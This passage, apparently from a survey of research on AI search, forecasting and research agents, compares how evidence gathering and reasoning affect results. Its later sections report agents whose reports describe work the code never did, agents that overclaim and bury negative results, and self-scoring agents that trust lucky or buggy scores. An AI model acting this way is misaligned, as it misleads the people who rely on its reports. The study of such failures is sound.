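On 1,200 separate questions, the trained agent found 32.0% of the needed evidence, compared with 27.5% for the comparison agent, with almost the same number of searches per question (2.55 and 2.45). When the two agents had found the same share of the evidence, their answers were about equally good. This isn't a clean test of how well the agents combine evidence, because the groups compared at each level contained different questions. Still, the results suggest that the improvement came mainly from learning to write better queries.

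These results favour the second explanation for CO-GRAFT's small query shares. Better queries help small agents, at least on questions that need several facts, but training with a final-answer reward doesn't achieve all of that improvement.

### Training reasoning habits first

Training can also target reasoning. *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-Training to Obtain Them* (Jin, Paladugu and Xiong, 2025) compared runs on 500 questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B did not. It identified four habits that distinguished the successful runs: checking information across sources, judging which sources to trust, changing the search strategy based on results, and correcting earlier mistakes.

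The Behavior Priming method first trains a small model to imitate Gemini runs that show all four habits, then applies ordinary reinforcement learning. The table gives Qwen3-1.7B's average score on three sets of web tasks after both stages.

| Runs imitated before reinforcement learning | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 13.9 |
| Random Gemini runs | 18.4 |
| Runs with correct answers | 20.0 |
| Runs with all four habits | 22.3 |

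Imitating Gemini without selecting for the habits produced more than half of the 8.4-point gain, and selecting for them added 3.9 points. Whether the imitated runs had reached the right answer made almost no difference. In a separate comparison, the model scored 23.5 after imitating runs with all four habits but wrong answers, and 23.6 after imitating similar runs with correct answers.

Reinforcement learning alone didn't produce these habits. Without priming, it reduced the share of runs in which the model corrected a mistake from 39.7% to 11.2%, and the share in which it weighed the authority of sources from 18.1% to 9.8%. Rewarding the habits directly made them far more common but gave worse results than ordinary reinforcement learning, probably because the model learned to imitate the wording of the habits without practicing them.

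Priming may improve search as well as integration. The selected runs were longer, averaging 6.8 steps compared with 4.6 for random Gemini runs, and primed models searched more. Changing strategy after a failed search redirects the search, and checking a fact against a second source requires finding that source. Jin and colleagues didn't hold the evidence fixed, so their results can't separate the effects of better search from those of better integration.

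### Why recall matters more in other comparisons

On BrowseComp-Plus, differences in recall explain more than half of stronger agents' lead over the weakest one. This finding seems to conflict with CO-GRAFT's small query shares, mostly because the two studies compared different things.

The questions were very different. CO-GRAFT's agents typically made one or two searches, and on Natural Questions the original wording already works well as a query. On BrowseComp-Plus, a keyword retriever given the full question finds almost none of the needed documents, and agents make dozens of searches. The s3 experiments show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Compared with a single search, Search-R1's documents brought no gain on Natural Questions but almost 15 points on MuSiQue, while s3's brought gains of 4 and 11 points, respectively.

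The models also had different weaknesses. The CO-GRAFT models had at most 7 billion parameters, and many could not reliably produce an answer in the required form before training. Correcting that gave them large gains unrelated to evidence. The BrowseComp-Plus agents were already competent at using tools, so differences in searching could affect their results more.

A third possible explanation is that CO-GRAFT counts deciding what to search for as reasoning. That decision comes before the query, and the query role covers only the wording of the search. In one HotpotQA run, the question was what the namesake of Toronto Pearson International Airport had organised to win the Nobel Peace Prize. The untrained model wrongly assumed that the airport was named after Samuel Leonard Tilley, a Canadian politician, so its search for Tilley's Nobel Prize was well worded but about the wrong person. The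 trained model looked up the airport first, found Lester B. Pearson, and reached the answer, the United Nations Emergency Force, after four searches.

The explanation that trained reasoning helps by directing the search is right about the definitions but probably accounts for little of the result in CO-GRAFT's own tests. If trained reasoning had helped mainly in this way, fixing the passages should have reduced its benefit, and giving them to the untrained model should have raised its score by more than the 3 points observed.

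Directing the search well is likely to matter more on longer tasks. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to notice what it had not yet found. During training, the model reviews each finished run in a fresh context, lists the conditions in the question, and checks which ones the evidence settles. If something is missing, it resumes the search. The reward depends partly on whether the review leads to a correct answer, with a penalty for relying on many reviews. After training, the agent works without these reviews.

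Lee and colleagues compared this agent with a Search-R1 agent that they trained on the same questions. This agent's accuracy on Natural Questions was 50.8%, compared with 45.9% for Search-R1, and its advantage was larger on MuSiQue, at 27.2% compared with 17.2%. As training progressed, it sent more varied queries and found more of the needed documents. The review is a reasoning task, yet much of its benefit appeared as better gathering. IterSynth's role swaps, described earlier, also suggest that much of the benefit of training lies in gathering, since performance fell more without the trained planner than without the trained note-taker.

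Even so, Lee and colleagues' agent answered only 10.3% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions, so its results are weak evidence about the strongest current agents. Repeating the CO-GRAFT experiment on similar questions, with a larger model and separate roles for planning and reading, would show how much the small query shares depend on easy searches and weak starting models.

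## Search and judgement in predicting events

An agent predicting a real event can't look up the answer or remember it from training, because the event hasn't happened yet. Researchers can still compare models on frozen evidence. Unlike the tasks in earlier sections, prediction has no oracle evidence, because no set of documents settles the question in advance. Even a careful forecaster with every relevant fact will sometimes give a low probability to something that happens, so researchers can learn little about gathering or integration from a single bad forecast.

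Most studies use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

### Changing the search service or the model

In ForecastGym, the collection of stored search results described earlier, Tao and colleagues changed the model and the search service separately. These are the Brier scores of the last forecasts before the outcome, on 144 questions from September 2026:

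| Model | Search service | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Tavily | 0.217 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Tavily | 0.218 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Tavily | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Tavily | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Parallel | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Exa | 0.213 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Serper | 0.255 |

Changing the search service moved Gemini's score by up to 0.043, while the four models differed by at most 0.027. But each range depends mainly on one poor result. Without Serper, the services differ by 0.006, and without Claude Sonnet 5, the models differ by 0.003. The experiment shows that a weak search service can lower scores as much as a weak model can. It doesn't show that the choice of service usually matters more, and models with more varied abilities would probably have differed more.

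Claude Sonnet 5 did badly mostly because it was overconfident. When it gave a probability near 5%, the event happened 38% of the time. In a separate test without notes from earlier dates, its score improved significantly when it read search results from Exa instead of Tavily, and came close to the other models' scores. How much its poor judgement seemed to lower its score therefore depended on the search results it read.

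All four models forecast less accurately without the evidence, scoring between 0.258 and 0.300, which is worse than always answering 50%. All four also did worse than the prices on the prediction markets the questions came from, which scored 0.176. People in these markets trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability.

To find out why the models trailed the market, Tao and colleagues examined the 111 cases with the largest gaps. For each case, a judge model, given the outcome, looked for a fact that would have improved the forecast and checked whether the forecasting models had seen it. Public information they had missed accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as information they had misread.

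One misreading involved a question about whether the Panama Canal would have more than 225 transits in one week. All the models had read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, yet three put the probability between 43% and 60%, while the market put it at 6%. In a case of missing information, every service returned projections of at most 46,000 first-week sales for an album. The market put the probability of more than 50,000 at 99%, and the album sold 61,000.

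The three-to-one ratio is only a rough guide. A judge that knows the outcome can easily find a fact that looks decisive in hindsight, and the judge here, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was also one of the forecasters. In addition, some facts were missing because the model that wrote the queries never searched for them, which is a failure in directing the search.

Serper's weakness looks more like poor relevance than slow indexing. By a simple test of shared words, 42% of its results were relevant to the question, compared with 66% of Tavily's, and the judge attributed none of the 111 cases to slow indexing. Fresher news may still help explain the best search service's lead. In one question about a film's average review score, reviews above the threshold appeared the day after release, and the models raised their forecasts sharply while the market stayed below 50%. A service that had indexed those reviews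 a day late would have looked much worse.

### Search, market prices and leaks

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested search on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public set of forecasting questions. It compared two search services, A and B, each with fixed and adaptive queries. The model either wrote three queries at the start (fixed) or chose each query after reading the earlier results (adaptive).

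| | Fixed queries | Adaptive queries |
|---|---|---|
| Service B | 0.1217 | 0.1182 |
| Service A | 0.1174 | 0.1140 |

With no search, the score was 0.1230, so the weakest combination hardly helped. The best combination scored 0.0077 better than the weakest. By Shapley values, the better service accounts for 56% of that improvement and adaptive queries for 44%, with almost no interaction between the two. However, Service A returns direct answers to questions, so it may be doing some of the reasoning as well as the searching.

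Several improvements required no new evidence. Averaging ten runs instead of using one improved the score from 0.1182 to 0.1140. Language models tend to give forecasts too close to 50%, and a formula that pushed the averages away from 50% improved the score further, to 0.1076. Together, these two steps improved the score by 0.0106, slightly more than the 0.0090 gained by adding search.

Alur and colleagues also had a model read and combine the ten forecasts. It scored 0.1168, worse than a plain average of them. When the model could search to settle disagreements between the forecasts, its score improved to 0.1125. Apparently, reasoning more about the same forecasts was not enough without a way to check them.

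A market price reflects what many traders know, so it may partly replace search. Alur and colleagues tested this on 76 questions from prediction markets:

| | No price | Price supplied |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The price alone brought 42% of the improvement that search alone did, but it reduced the effect of search by only about a tenth. Search improved the score by 0.031 without the price and by 0.028 with it. These scores support a weaker conclusion than that of Alur and colleagues, who conclude that access to prices greatly reduces the effect of search.

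That may be too low, because the model made poor use of the price. Repeating the price as the forecast would have scored 0.096, better than the model scored with the price and no search. Measured against 0.096, search improved the score by 0.021, which would mean that the price replaced about a third of search's contribution.

Search helped much more in a live test in August 2025. On 64 markets that closed within days, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without, while the market prices scored 0.111. Outdated training data probably explains part of the difference from the ForecastBench result. Training data for OpenAI's o3, a leading model of the time, ended in May 2024, about two months before the ForecastBench questions but more than a year before the live ones.

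Live tests also keep outcomes from leaking into the search results. When Tao and colleagues repeated their searches after the events and gave Gemini the leaky results, its score improved from 0.224 to 0.137 with Tavily and to 0.080 with Exa (lower is better). These false gains are two to three times as large as the difference between the best and worst search services.

Alur and colleagues estimate that only about 1.65% of their search results contained information from after the forecast date, and removing every result that a judge model flagged changed the score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. But the judge missed 9 of the 25 leaks that people found in a sample, which makes this check less reassuring. Leaks can't explain the live results, though, so at least some of the benefit of search is real.

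### Asking for a causal graph

*WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether structured reasoning, in addition to search, helps agents predict events. Agents answered questions about past events, each with a simulated date, usually halfway between the question's opening and its outcome. They could search only stored articles from before that date. In some conditions, they also had to build a causal graph, a diagram of how dated events affect one another and the outcome.

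The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over six models.

| | No graph | Causal graph |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 58.7% | 56.6% |
| Search | 68.8% | 64.4% |

Search raised accuracy by 10.1 points without a graph and 7.8 with one. The graph lowered accuracy with or without search, and adding it to search worsened the Brier score of every model. Chi and colleagues suggest roughly that building a graph may encourage an agent to produce a causal explanation without helping it turn that explanation into a probability. The agents that built graphs also cited a smaller share of relevant sources (58.5% compared with 62.9%), so the extra task may have distracted them from searching.

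Chi and colleagues found that agents' graphs included 9.8% of the events that a later analysis ranked as most important when the agents used search, compared with 4.9% without it. They credit graph building with helping agents identify important events, but the agents built graphs in both cases, so the difference shows the benefit of search rather than graph building.

The date of the evidence mattered about as much as having search at all. When graph-building agents could read articles up to the day before the outcome, their accuracy rose from 64.4% to 74.7%. A search service that consistently returned more recent articles than another could therefore have a large advantage even if it ranked pages no better.

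Prior knowledge can distort these comparisons too. Chi and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, without search, answered 69.2% of all the questions correctly but only 52.7% of those that opened after its training data ended. The averages in the table exclude questions that opened before each model's training data ended.

### Bias, information and noise

The Brier score combines several kinds of error. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a statistical model that separates them. Bias is a systematic tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is the part of the variation in forecasts that follows the outcomes. Noise is the part unrelated to the outcomes.

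They illustrate the three with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters predict the chance of two heads. The true chance is 25%. Working out the expected Brier scores shows how each part affects accuracy:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing about the tosses | Always 25% | 0.188 |
| Wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time (bias) | Always 36% | 0.200 |
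| Sees the first toss (information) | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
| Sees an unrelated toss and takes it for the first (noise) | 0% or 50% | 0.250 |

The last two forecasters reason in the same way and give the same forecasts equally often, but one does much better only because the toss it saw was relevant. The noisy forecaster would have done better with no evidence.

For real events, the model assumes a hidden quantity Z*, the sum of every signal that bears on the event, which happens if Z* is above zero. Z is the forecaster's own reading of the signals, before converting it to a probability. The three parts are:

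bias = average of Z − average of Z*

information = covariance of Z and Z*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Researchers can't separate the three parts using a single forecast, so they estimate them from many forecasts on many questions. To explain why one group of forecasters outperforms another, they use Shapley values to divide the difference in the groups' Brier scores among the three parts.

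Satopää and colleagues applied this to a forecasting tournament that US intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Some participants received training in probability, some worked in teams, and the best worked together as "superforecasters". Lower noise explained most of the improvement in all three cases, even for the training, which included advice on avoiding biases.

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used the same method on language models. They trained copies of gpt-oss-120b with five rewards for accurate forecasts, then tested the copies on 965 questions. Every copy read the same news summaries, so none could gain by searching better.

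The table shows three of the five copies. The last three columns give each part's contribution as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score, which was 0.1861.

| Reward used in training | Brier score | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | 0.1653 | 6.1% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Brier score | 0.1648 | 5.8% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Score that stresses forecasts near 50% | 0.1731 | 3.7% | 3.7% | −1.6% |

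The first two copies improved by almost the same amount, but one gained more from lower noise and the other from more information. This difference remained when Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times for each of these two rewards. They trained the other copies only once, so those results are less certain.

Lower bias contributed most to the improvement in both cases, and it may have been easy to learn. Only 27% of the training questions had the answer "yes", and the trained models gave low probabilities more often than the untrained one. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning that the answer to most of these questions is "no".

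### Is lower noise a sign of coherence?

Information and noise are not reliable measures of gathering and integration, respectively. In the experiment by Turtel and colleagues, information rose although the evidence stayed the same, so the models must have learned to get more out of the same summaries. A model can also become noisier by reading irrelevant pages, as the forecaster with the unrelated toss did. Satopää and colleagues define noise by its effect on forecasts and do not specify its causes.

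Noise can also fall with no improvement in reasoning. For example, if a forecaster answers 20% to every question, the forecasts have no noise but carry no information about the outcomes. In a follow-up study, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. Averaging ten runs of the same agent probably helps for the same reason, even though the individual runs reason no better than before.

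In ForecastGym, keeping notes made Gemini's forecasts much steadier but only slightly more accurate. Gemini normally kept its previous forecast and a few notes from one date to the next. Without them, its forecasts moved by 8.4 percentage points between dates instead of 4.5, but its average Brier score worsened only from 0.228 to 0.237. Notes can also carry a mistake from one forecast to the next. Before an interest-rate decision by Norway's central bank, all four models kept noting that inflation was easing and gradually lowered their forecasts of a rise. The market moved the other way, and the bank raised rates.

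Lower noise is therefore only a weak sign that a model integrates evidence better, unless the forecasts being compared use the same evidence and each comes from a single run. Even then, it shows only that the model's judgements have less variation unrelated to the outcome. Determining whether those judgements follow from the evidence requires checking what the evidence implies.

### When the papers point to the answer

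Wu, Liang and colleagues (2026) could make that check in *RAP* because their questions concern counts of papers. They sorted 356,357 machine-learning papers into fields and research directions, then asked agents whether a direction's share of its field's papers had risen or fallen in the latest half-year, and whether it would rise or fall in the next. Agents could search papers from before a cutoff date but couldn't see the shares.

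| Model | Latest change, no search | Latest change, search | Next change, no search | Next change, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 52.3% | 72.6% | 53.1% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 49.3% | 64.1% | 49.5% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 49.3% | 63.6% | 49.5% | 47.8% |

Random guessing would score 50%. Search helped all three models recognise a change that had already happened, but it did not make any of them more accurate at predicting the next one.

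For the latest change, Wu and colleagues also worked out the answer implied by the papers each agent had in view at the end of its search. This implied answer was right 77.0% of the time for GPT-6 Sol and 76.2% of the time for Qwen3.8-27B. The two agents had almost equally good evidence, so nearly all of the nine-point gap in accuracy between their own answers came from how they used it. But on BrowseComp-Plus, most of the gap between GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B came from searching.

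The papers may look more informative than they were to the agents. The implied answers depend on how a model sorted the papers into directions. The agents never saw this sorting, which also determined the correct answers. When two researchers sorted 100 of the papers, at least one of their directions matched the model's for 78% of the papers for one researcher and 63% for the other. This problem affects both agents equally, so it doesn't explain the gap between them.

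Two further experiments tested why forecasts didn't improve. In the first, Wu and colleagues had each model predict the next change using the searches and papers it had collected to identify the latest one. Accuracy fell for three of the four models, so collecting the wrong kind of evidence doesn't fully explain why the forecasts failed.

The second experiment kept the investigation fixed and changed only how the model made its judgement. The model first said what had changed recently, then made its forecast. In the control, it made the forecast twice instead. GPT-6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did worse when they assessed the recent change first, and the other two models showed no consistent benefit in accuracy. GPT-6 Sol identified 66.5% of the recent rises and falls correctly, so recognising recent changes did not help it predict later ones.

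Part of the reason may be that recent changes tend to reverse. An unusually high number of papers in one half-year looks like growth, and the return to a more typical number in the next looks like decline. Consistent with this, GPT-6 Sol's final forecasts were eight to nine points more accurate than predicting that the recent change would continue.

The shifts may also be nearly impossible to predict from the papers alone. Wu and colleagues compared the agents with guessing and fixed searches, but not with human experts or a statistical forecast based on past shares. Without such a comparison, the flat forecasting scores can't show whether better evidence or better judgement would help.

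## Research that depends on experiments

In the tasks covered so far, the evidence already existed and the agent had to find it. But an agent can't look up whether a new training method works if nobody has tried it. It has to design an experiment, write the code, run it and judge the result. Gathering information therefore includes choosing and running experiments, and integration includes judging what a result shows.

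Recall no longer works as a measure of gathering, because there is no list of the experiments that a question needs. The product formula still applies if we split the chance of getting decisive evidence into two parts:

chance of success = c × e × u

Here c is the chance that the agent chooses an experiment that could settle the question, e is the chance that it runs the experiment properly, and u is the chance that it draws the right conclusion. If these are 0.4, 0.9 and 0.8, the agent succeeds 29% of the time. Raising e to 1 would increase that to 32%, and raising c to 1 would increase it to 72%. Both changes count as better information gathering, but choosing the experiment is part of search direction.

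Suppose an agent is testing whether a change to a training program makes a model learn faster. If it runs out of computing time before comparing the two versions, it lacks evidence. If it compares them only on a tiny artificial dataset, it has chosen a poor experiment. If the new version wins once by luck and the agent reports an improvement, it has made a poor inference. These categories overlap, since a careful agent would have repeated the comparison after a single win.

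### What access to the literature adds

Research also builds on earlier work, so an agent can still find some of its evidence by searching. Miao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, measured how much this helps in mathematics. Their agent, PACE, tried to prove 51 published results from 24 papers in applied mathematics, mostly about optimisation. It received the statement of each result without the proof, and a separate model graded its attempt against a hidden list of steps. The agent and its underlying model stayed the same while its access to the literature changed:

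| Access | Complete proofs | Graded score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No web | 18 (35.29%) | 70.28 |
| Titles and abstracts from before a cutoff date | 20 (39.22%) | 75.16 |
| Live web | 29 (56.86%) | 80.82 |

Access to abstracts added two complete proofs, and access to the live web added nine more. Some of those nine may be copies, because the live web may include the published proofs. But it also includes the full text of earlier papers, which the abstracts-only condition withheld, so legitimate access to the literature could add well over two proofs. A test with a frozen collection of full papers that excludes the solutions would give a better estimate.

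Changing how the model worked made a larger difference than adding abstracts. With the same model (GPT-5.6 Sol) and the same abstracts, a single direct attempt at each problem produced 11 complete proofs, the best rival system produced 17, and PACE produced 20. Even without any literature, PACE completed more proofs than any rival did with abstracts. However, each system had its own stopping rules, so extra computation may explain part of PACE's lead.

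PACE stores every intermediate result with the assumptions behind it. If the agent revises the statement it is trying to prove, the program marks the affected results for rechecking. Miao and colleagues removed this feature on one open problem, about how fast an optimisation algorithm can converge, and human reviewers' score fell from 6 to 2 out of 7. One problem is weak evidence, but the run shows why rechecking could matter. The agent had assumed a limit on how sharply a function can curve, then built a counterexample that ruled out the assumption. It kept a weaker limit that holds only near the solution and proved that the algorithm stays in that region. A counterexample is probably the closest thing to an experiment in mathematics, and the agent produces it by reasoning, so it is hard to separate gathering information from integrating it.

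Abstracts help only if the agent finds the right ones, and the paper a project needs may not look related to it. *ScholarCatalyst* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from 207 recent computer-science papers, whose lead authors identified earlier work that had advanced their project or could have. The benchmark has 894 research questions, each describing a problem as it stood before the authors solved it, and about 191,000 papers to search.

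The best embedding retriever placed 48% of the credited papers in its first 20 results, while the best agent built on a model older than the projects reached 42%. Kim and colleagues conclude that an agent does no better than a single embedding search. The 48% probably overstates the retriever's performance, because it had helped select the papers that the authors judged. The agent used a different retriever, which scores about 44% on its own. The conclusion still holds against that score, but the agent trails by only about two percentage points.

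The papers that authors rejected were at least as similar to the question as the ones they credited, so a search for similar text can't separate them. Having a model rewrite the question didn't consistently help. In another test, an agent searching normally on each project's central question found 39% of the credited papers. This rose to 50% when it also had the finished paper's title and abstract, and to 74% with that paper's bibliography. Letting an agent read beyond the abstracts of the papers it found changed recall by at most 4 points.

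Kim and colleagues infer that the main difficulty is knowing what to search for. This seems right, although the bibliography contains 95% of the credited papers and so nearly reveals the answer. An agent apparently needs some idea of the solution before it can find the paper that would suggest that solution. The labels also depend on the authors' hindsight. For one paper, coauthors identified only 43–60% of the work the first author had credited, so even an expert might score well below 100%.

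### More experiments and more reliable scores

An agent that runs experiments is limited by how many it can run and how far it can trust the results. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) studied both limits on 30 past Kaggle competitions, in which people competed to build the most accurate predictive model. The system, also called AIRA2, runs eight agents at once, each with its own graphics processor (GPU). An agent takes an earlier solution from a shared pool, changes it or combines it with another, and returns the result to the pool. Solutions with higher scores are more likely to be picked.

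The table shows the effect of removing one part at a time. The scores are percentile ranks, so a score of 75 means the system beat about three quarters of the human entrants.

| Version | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| One GPU instead of eight | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Eight GPUs, no shared pool | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Agents test and score their own solutions | 56.8 | 56.3 |
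| One model response per attempt, with no chance to run code and revise | 68.6 | 73.7 |

Limiting the system to one GPU lowered its score after a day by 15 points. Replacing Gemini 3.0 with Gemini 3.1 raised the full system's score by 9.7 points over the same period, so in this comparison running more experiments helped more than upgrading the model.

However, extra experiments helped much less when the agents couldn't build on each other's results. After 72 hours, eight GPUs without the shared pool did little better than one GPU with it. Throughput and the use of earlier results therefore seem to interact, much as gathering and integration do in the product formula. Calculating the Shapley values would also require a score for one GPU without the pool, which Hambardzumyan and colleagues don't report.

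They also fitted a formula for the percentile rank P after t hours with N agents, with logarithms to base 10:

P = 100 × g ÷ (g + 1)

g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

For a 24-hour run, the formula implies that a second agent adds about 7 points, while going from eight agents to sixteen would add about 3. The second figure is an extrapolation, since the largest test used eight agents.

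The reliability of the scores mattered even more than throughput in the longer runs. When agents pick the highest of many noisy scores, they tend to pick a solution that scored well partly by luck. If 100 solutions are equally good and their measured scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest-scoring one will look about 2.5 points better than it is. In the full system, a separate program scores every solution on the same held-back data, whose answers the agents never see. A second held-back set determines which solution to submit. When agents instead chose their own test data and reported their own scores, the final rank was almost 20 points lower after 72 hours, and the last two days brought no improvement.

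Earlier researchers had attributed this kind of stagnation to overfitting, in which solutions become too closely adapted to the data used to compare them. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested this by choosing the final submission with the same scores that had guided the search. Overfitting should have made those submissions worse on new data as the search went on, but they kept getting better. The more likely causes are luck in which data was used for testing and faulty measurements, including a bug that gave some solutions perfect scores. The new procedure keeps the test data constant, hides the answers and takes scoring away from the agents. Because it makes these changes together, the experiment doesn't show which mattered most.

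The agents that scored themselves could still run many experiments, but the results were poor evidence. This problem is closer to missing evidence than to poor inference, although a careful researcher might have distrusted a perfect score.

### Choosing the next experiment

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) kept the number of experiments fixed and varied how agents chose them. Six agents worked on 18 machine-learning tasks, such as making a model fairer or protecting the privacy of its training data. All used GPT-5.4, the same code editor and the same program for running experiments. Each agent had three runs per task, with 100 experiments per run. The score is the improvement over the starting program divided by the difference between the best and worst possible results.

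The simplest agent, a hill-climber, had an average score of 0.192. It makes one change at a time and keeps it only if the validation score improves. The most complex agent scored 0.193 with a tree search, which keeps many versions of the program, returns to the most promising ones and records what it has learned in a journal. The other four agents scored between 0.132 and 0.178. The lowest-ranked was also a tree search, so a more complex method of choosing experiments doesn't reliably give better results.

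These averages depend heavily on a few tasks. Two of the 18, one on privacy and one on learning a series of tasks without forgetting, account for about 80% of the gap between the hill-climber and the lowest-ranked agent.

Zou and colleagues suggest that hill-climbing works well when many small changes bring improvements, and that broader search works better when few do. They built a seventh agent that starts as a hill-climber and explores several branches once progress stops, and it scored 0.208. They developed this idea from results on the same 18 tasks, so the idea still needs testing on new tasks.

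The study compares ways of organising a search. GPT-5.4 proposed the changes in every agent, while the strategy determined which version of the program to change and which earlier results the model saw. The results therefore do not show that the choice of experiment hardly matters, and they provide little evidence about the value of better ideas. Testing that value would require different models under the same strategy.

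The amount of text an agent processed had almost no rank correlation with its final score (−0.005). Runs that found their first improvement early tended to finish with higher scores, but this correlation combines all 18 tasks, and an easy task would produce both an early improvement and a large one.

### Failures in 800 research runs

In those competitions and tasks, the agent can tell from a score whether it is making progress. Much research has no such score. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 tasks, 70 of them without a target score, built from published papers in seven scientific fields. The agent learns what earlier work had established and what remained puzzling, but not how the published paper resolved that puzzle. It then has to form a hypothesis, search the literature, run experiments on a computer, write a report and review its own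 work.

Eight combinations of model and harness attempted every task. Experts read a sample of the 800 runs and identified 45 patterns of failure. A judge agent then checked every run for them. The judge could inspect the code, data and logs as well as the report, so it could detect when an agent described work it hadn't done.

Fei and colleagues group the patterns by root cause. Sorting some of the most common ones by the three kinds of failure used here gives a different view:

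| Kind of failure | Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Searched too little of the literature | 54.9% |
| Poor choice of experiment | Tested the method in a way that it could hardly fail | 69.0% |
| | Measured something other than what the task required | 68.1% |
| | Ran an experiment that did not test the hypothesis | 52.5% |
| Poor inference | Found a serious flaw but left the conclusion unchanged | 82.5% |
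| | Claimed too much and played down negative results | 78.1% |
| | Drew a conclusion that the method did not support | 77.5% |

Some patterns don't fit any of the three. In 72.1% of runs, the report described a procedure that the code did not carry out, which may be a failure of honesty or of record-keeping. Crashes and other engineering problems made up only 7.9% of the failures found.

The table doesn't establish that poor inference is the main obstacle. A typical run contained about 16 failures, and Fei and colleagues did not test whether fixing any one kind would improve the research. A bad experiment can also cause a bad conclusion. If a test can hardly fail, a positive result is weak evidence, and the agent is likely to claim too much.

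Two of their examples are easier to classify. In one, an agent compared a simple model for predicting a building's energy use with a neural network, and reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network had barely learned anything. The agent noticed this and called its main finding "uninterpretable" in its review, yet still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure. Leading with that figure was poor inference, although the remedy was another experiment comparing the simple model with a working baseline.

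In the other example, the task was to recover hidden physical quantities in six problems, and the score was the average of all six. One problem scored −12.1, which greatly lowered the average. The agent identified this problem as the main weakness, tried once to fix it, and then spent the rest of its effort raising another problem's score from 0.38 to 0.79. It interpreted the results correctly but made a poor choice about what to work on next.

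The judge agreed fairly well with human experts on 50 runs (Cohen's kappa was 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). However, Fei and colleagues are less confident in the patterns that require judging the agent's thinking, including the most common one, in which the agent finds a flaw but leaves its conclusion unchanged.

Fei and colleagues also conclude that the weakness lies in the models, because the same patterns appeared in all eight combinations of model and harness. The design gives this only limited support, because no model ran in more than one harness. Six models shared one harness, and the other two each had their own. A different harness might, for example, reject a report until the agent had dealt with the flaws in its review. They acknowledge that they did not test such a remedy.

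### Two papers that reviewers rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used better judges but far fewer tasks. They gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors review the results. Because the papers weren't public, the agents couldn't find the answers online or recall them from training. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a certain kind of model for tables is given data that no longer resembles its earlier data.

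Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and money for GPUs. The agents reviewed the literature, fixed broken GPU environments, and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. But the original authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Both papers describe the agents' early hypotheses as reasonable and similar to the authors' own, but the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave them up quickly. The persona agent had planned to spend 36–48 hours comparing three methods, but after about five hours it settled on the first one that showed promise. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. These experiments were poorly chosen, because when a small test finds no effect, either the idea is bad or the test is too weak to detect one.

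The second agent then also made a poor inference. It argued that because a few signals inside the model had failed, no useful signal existed there. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap".

Some evidence was also missing, but mostly because of the agents' own choices. Both runs spent less than half of the money for model use. The agents received many automated reviews that raised the same main objections as the human experts, including objections to the choice of data, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. More feedback would therefore probably not have helped unless the agents had used it to design better experiments.

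Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol in its own harness, Codex. This agent found a real dataset in which the data had changed over time, a clear improvement. But it spent most of its money trying hypotheses and had little left when it began to test one at a larger scale. Missing evidence was a more direct cause of the weak result in this run, although the evidence was missing because the agent had planned poorly.

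Two research questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail in this way. The reviewers had already answered the same questions by their own methods, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues add that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which could have affected how they read the logs. The coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, judged poorly or became stuck on early beliefs.

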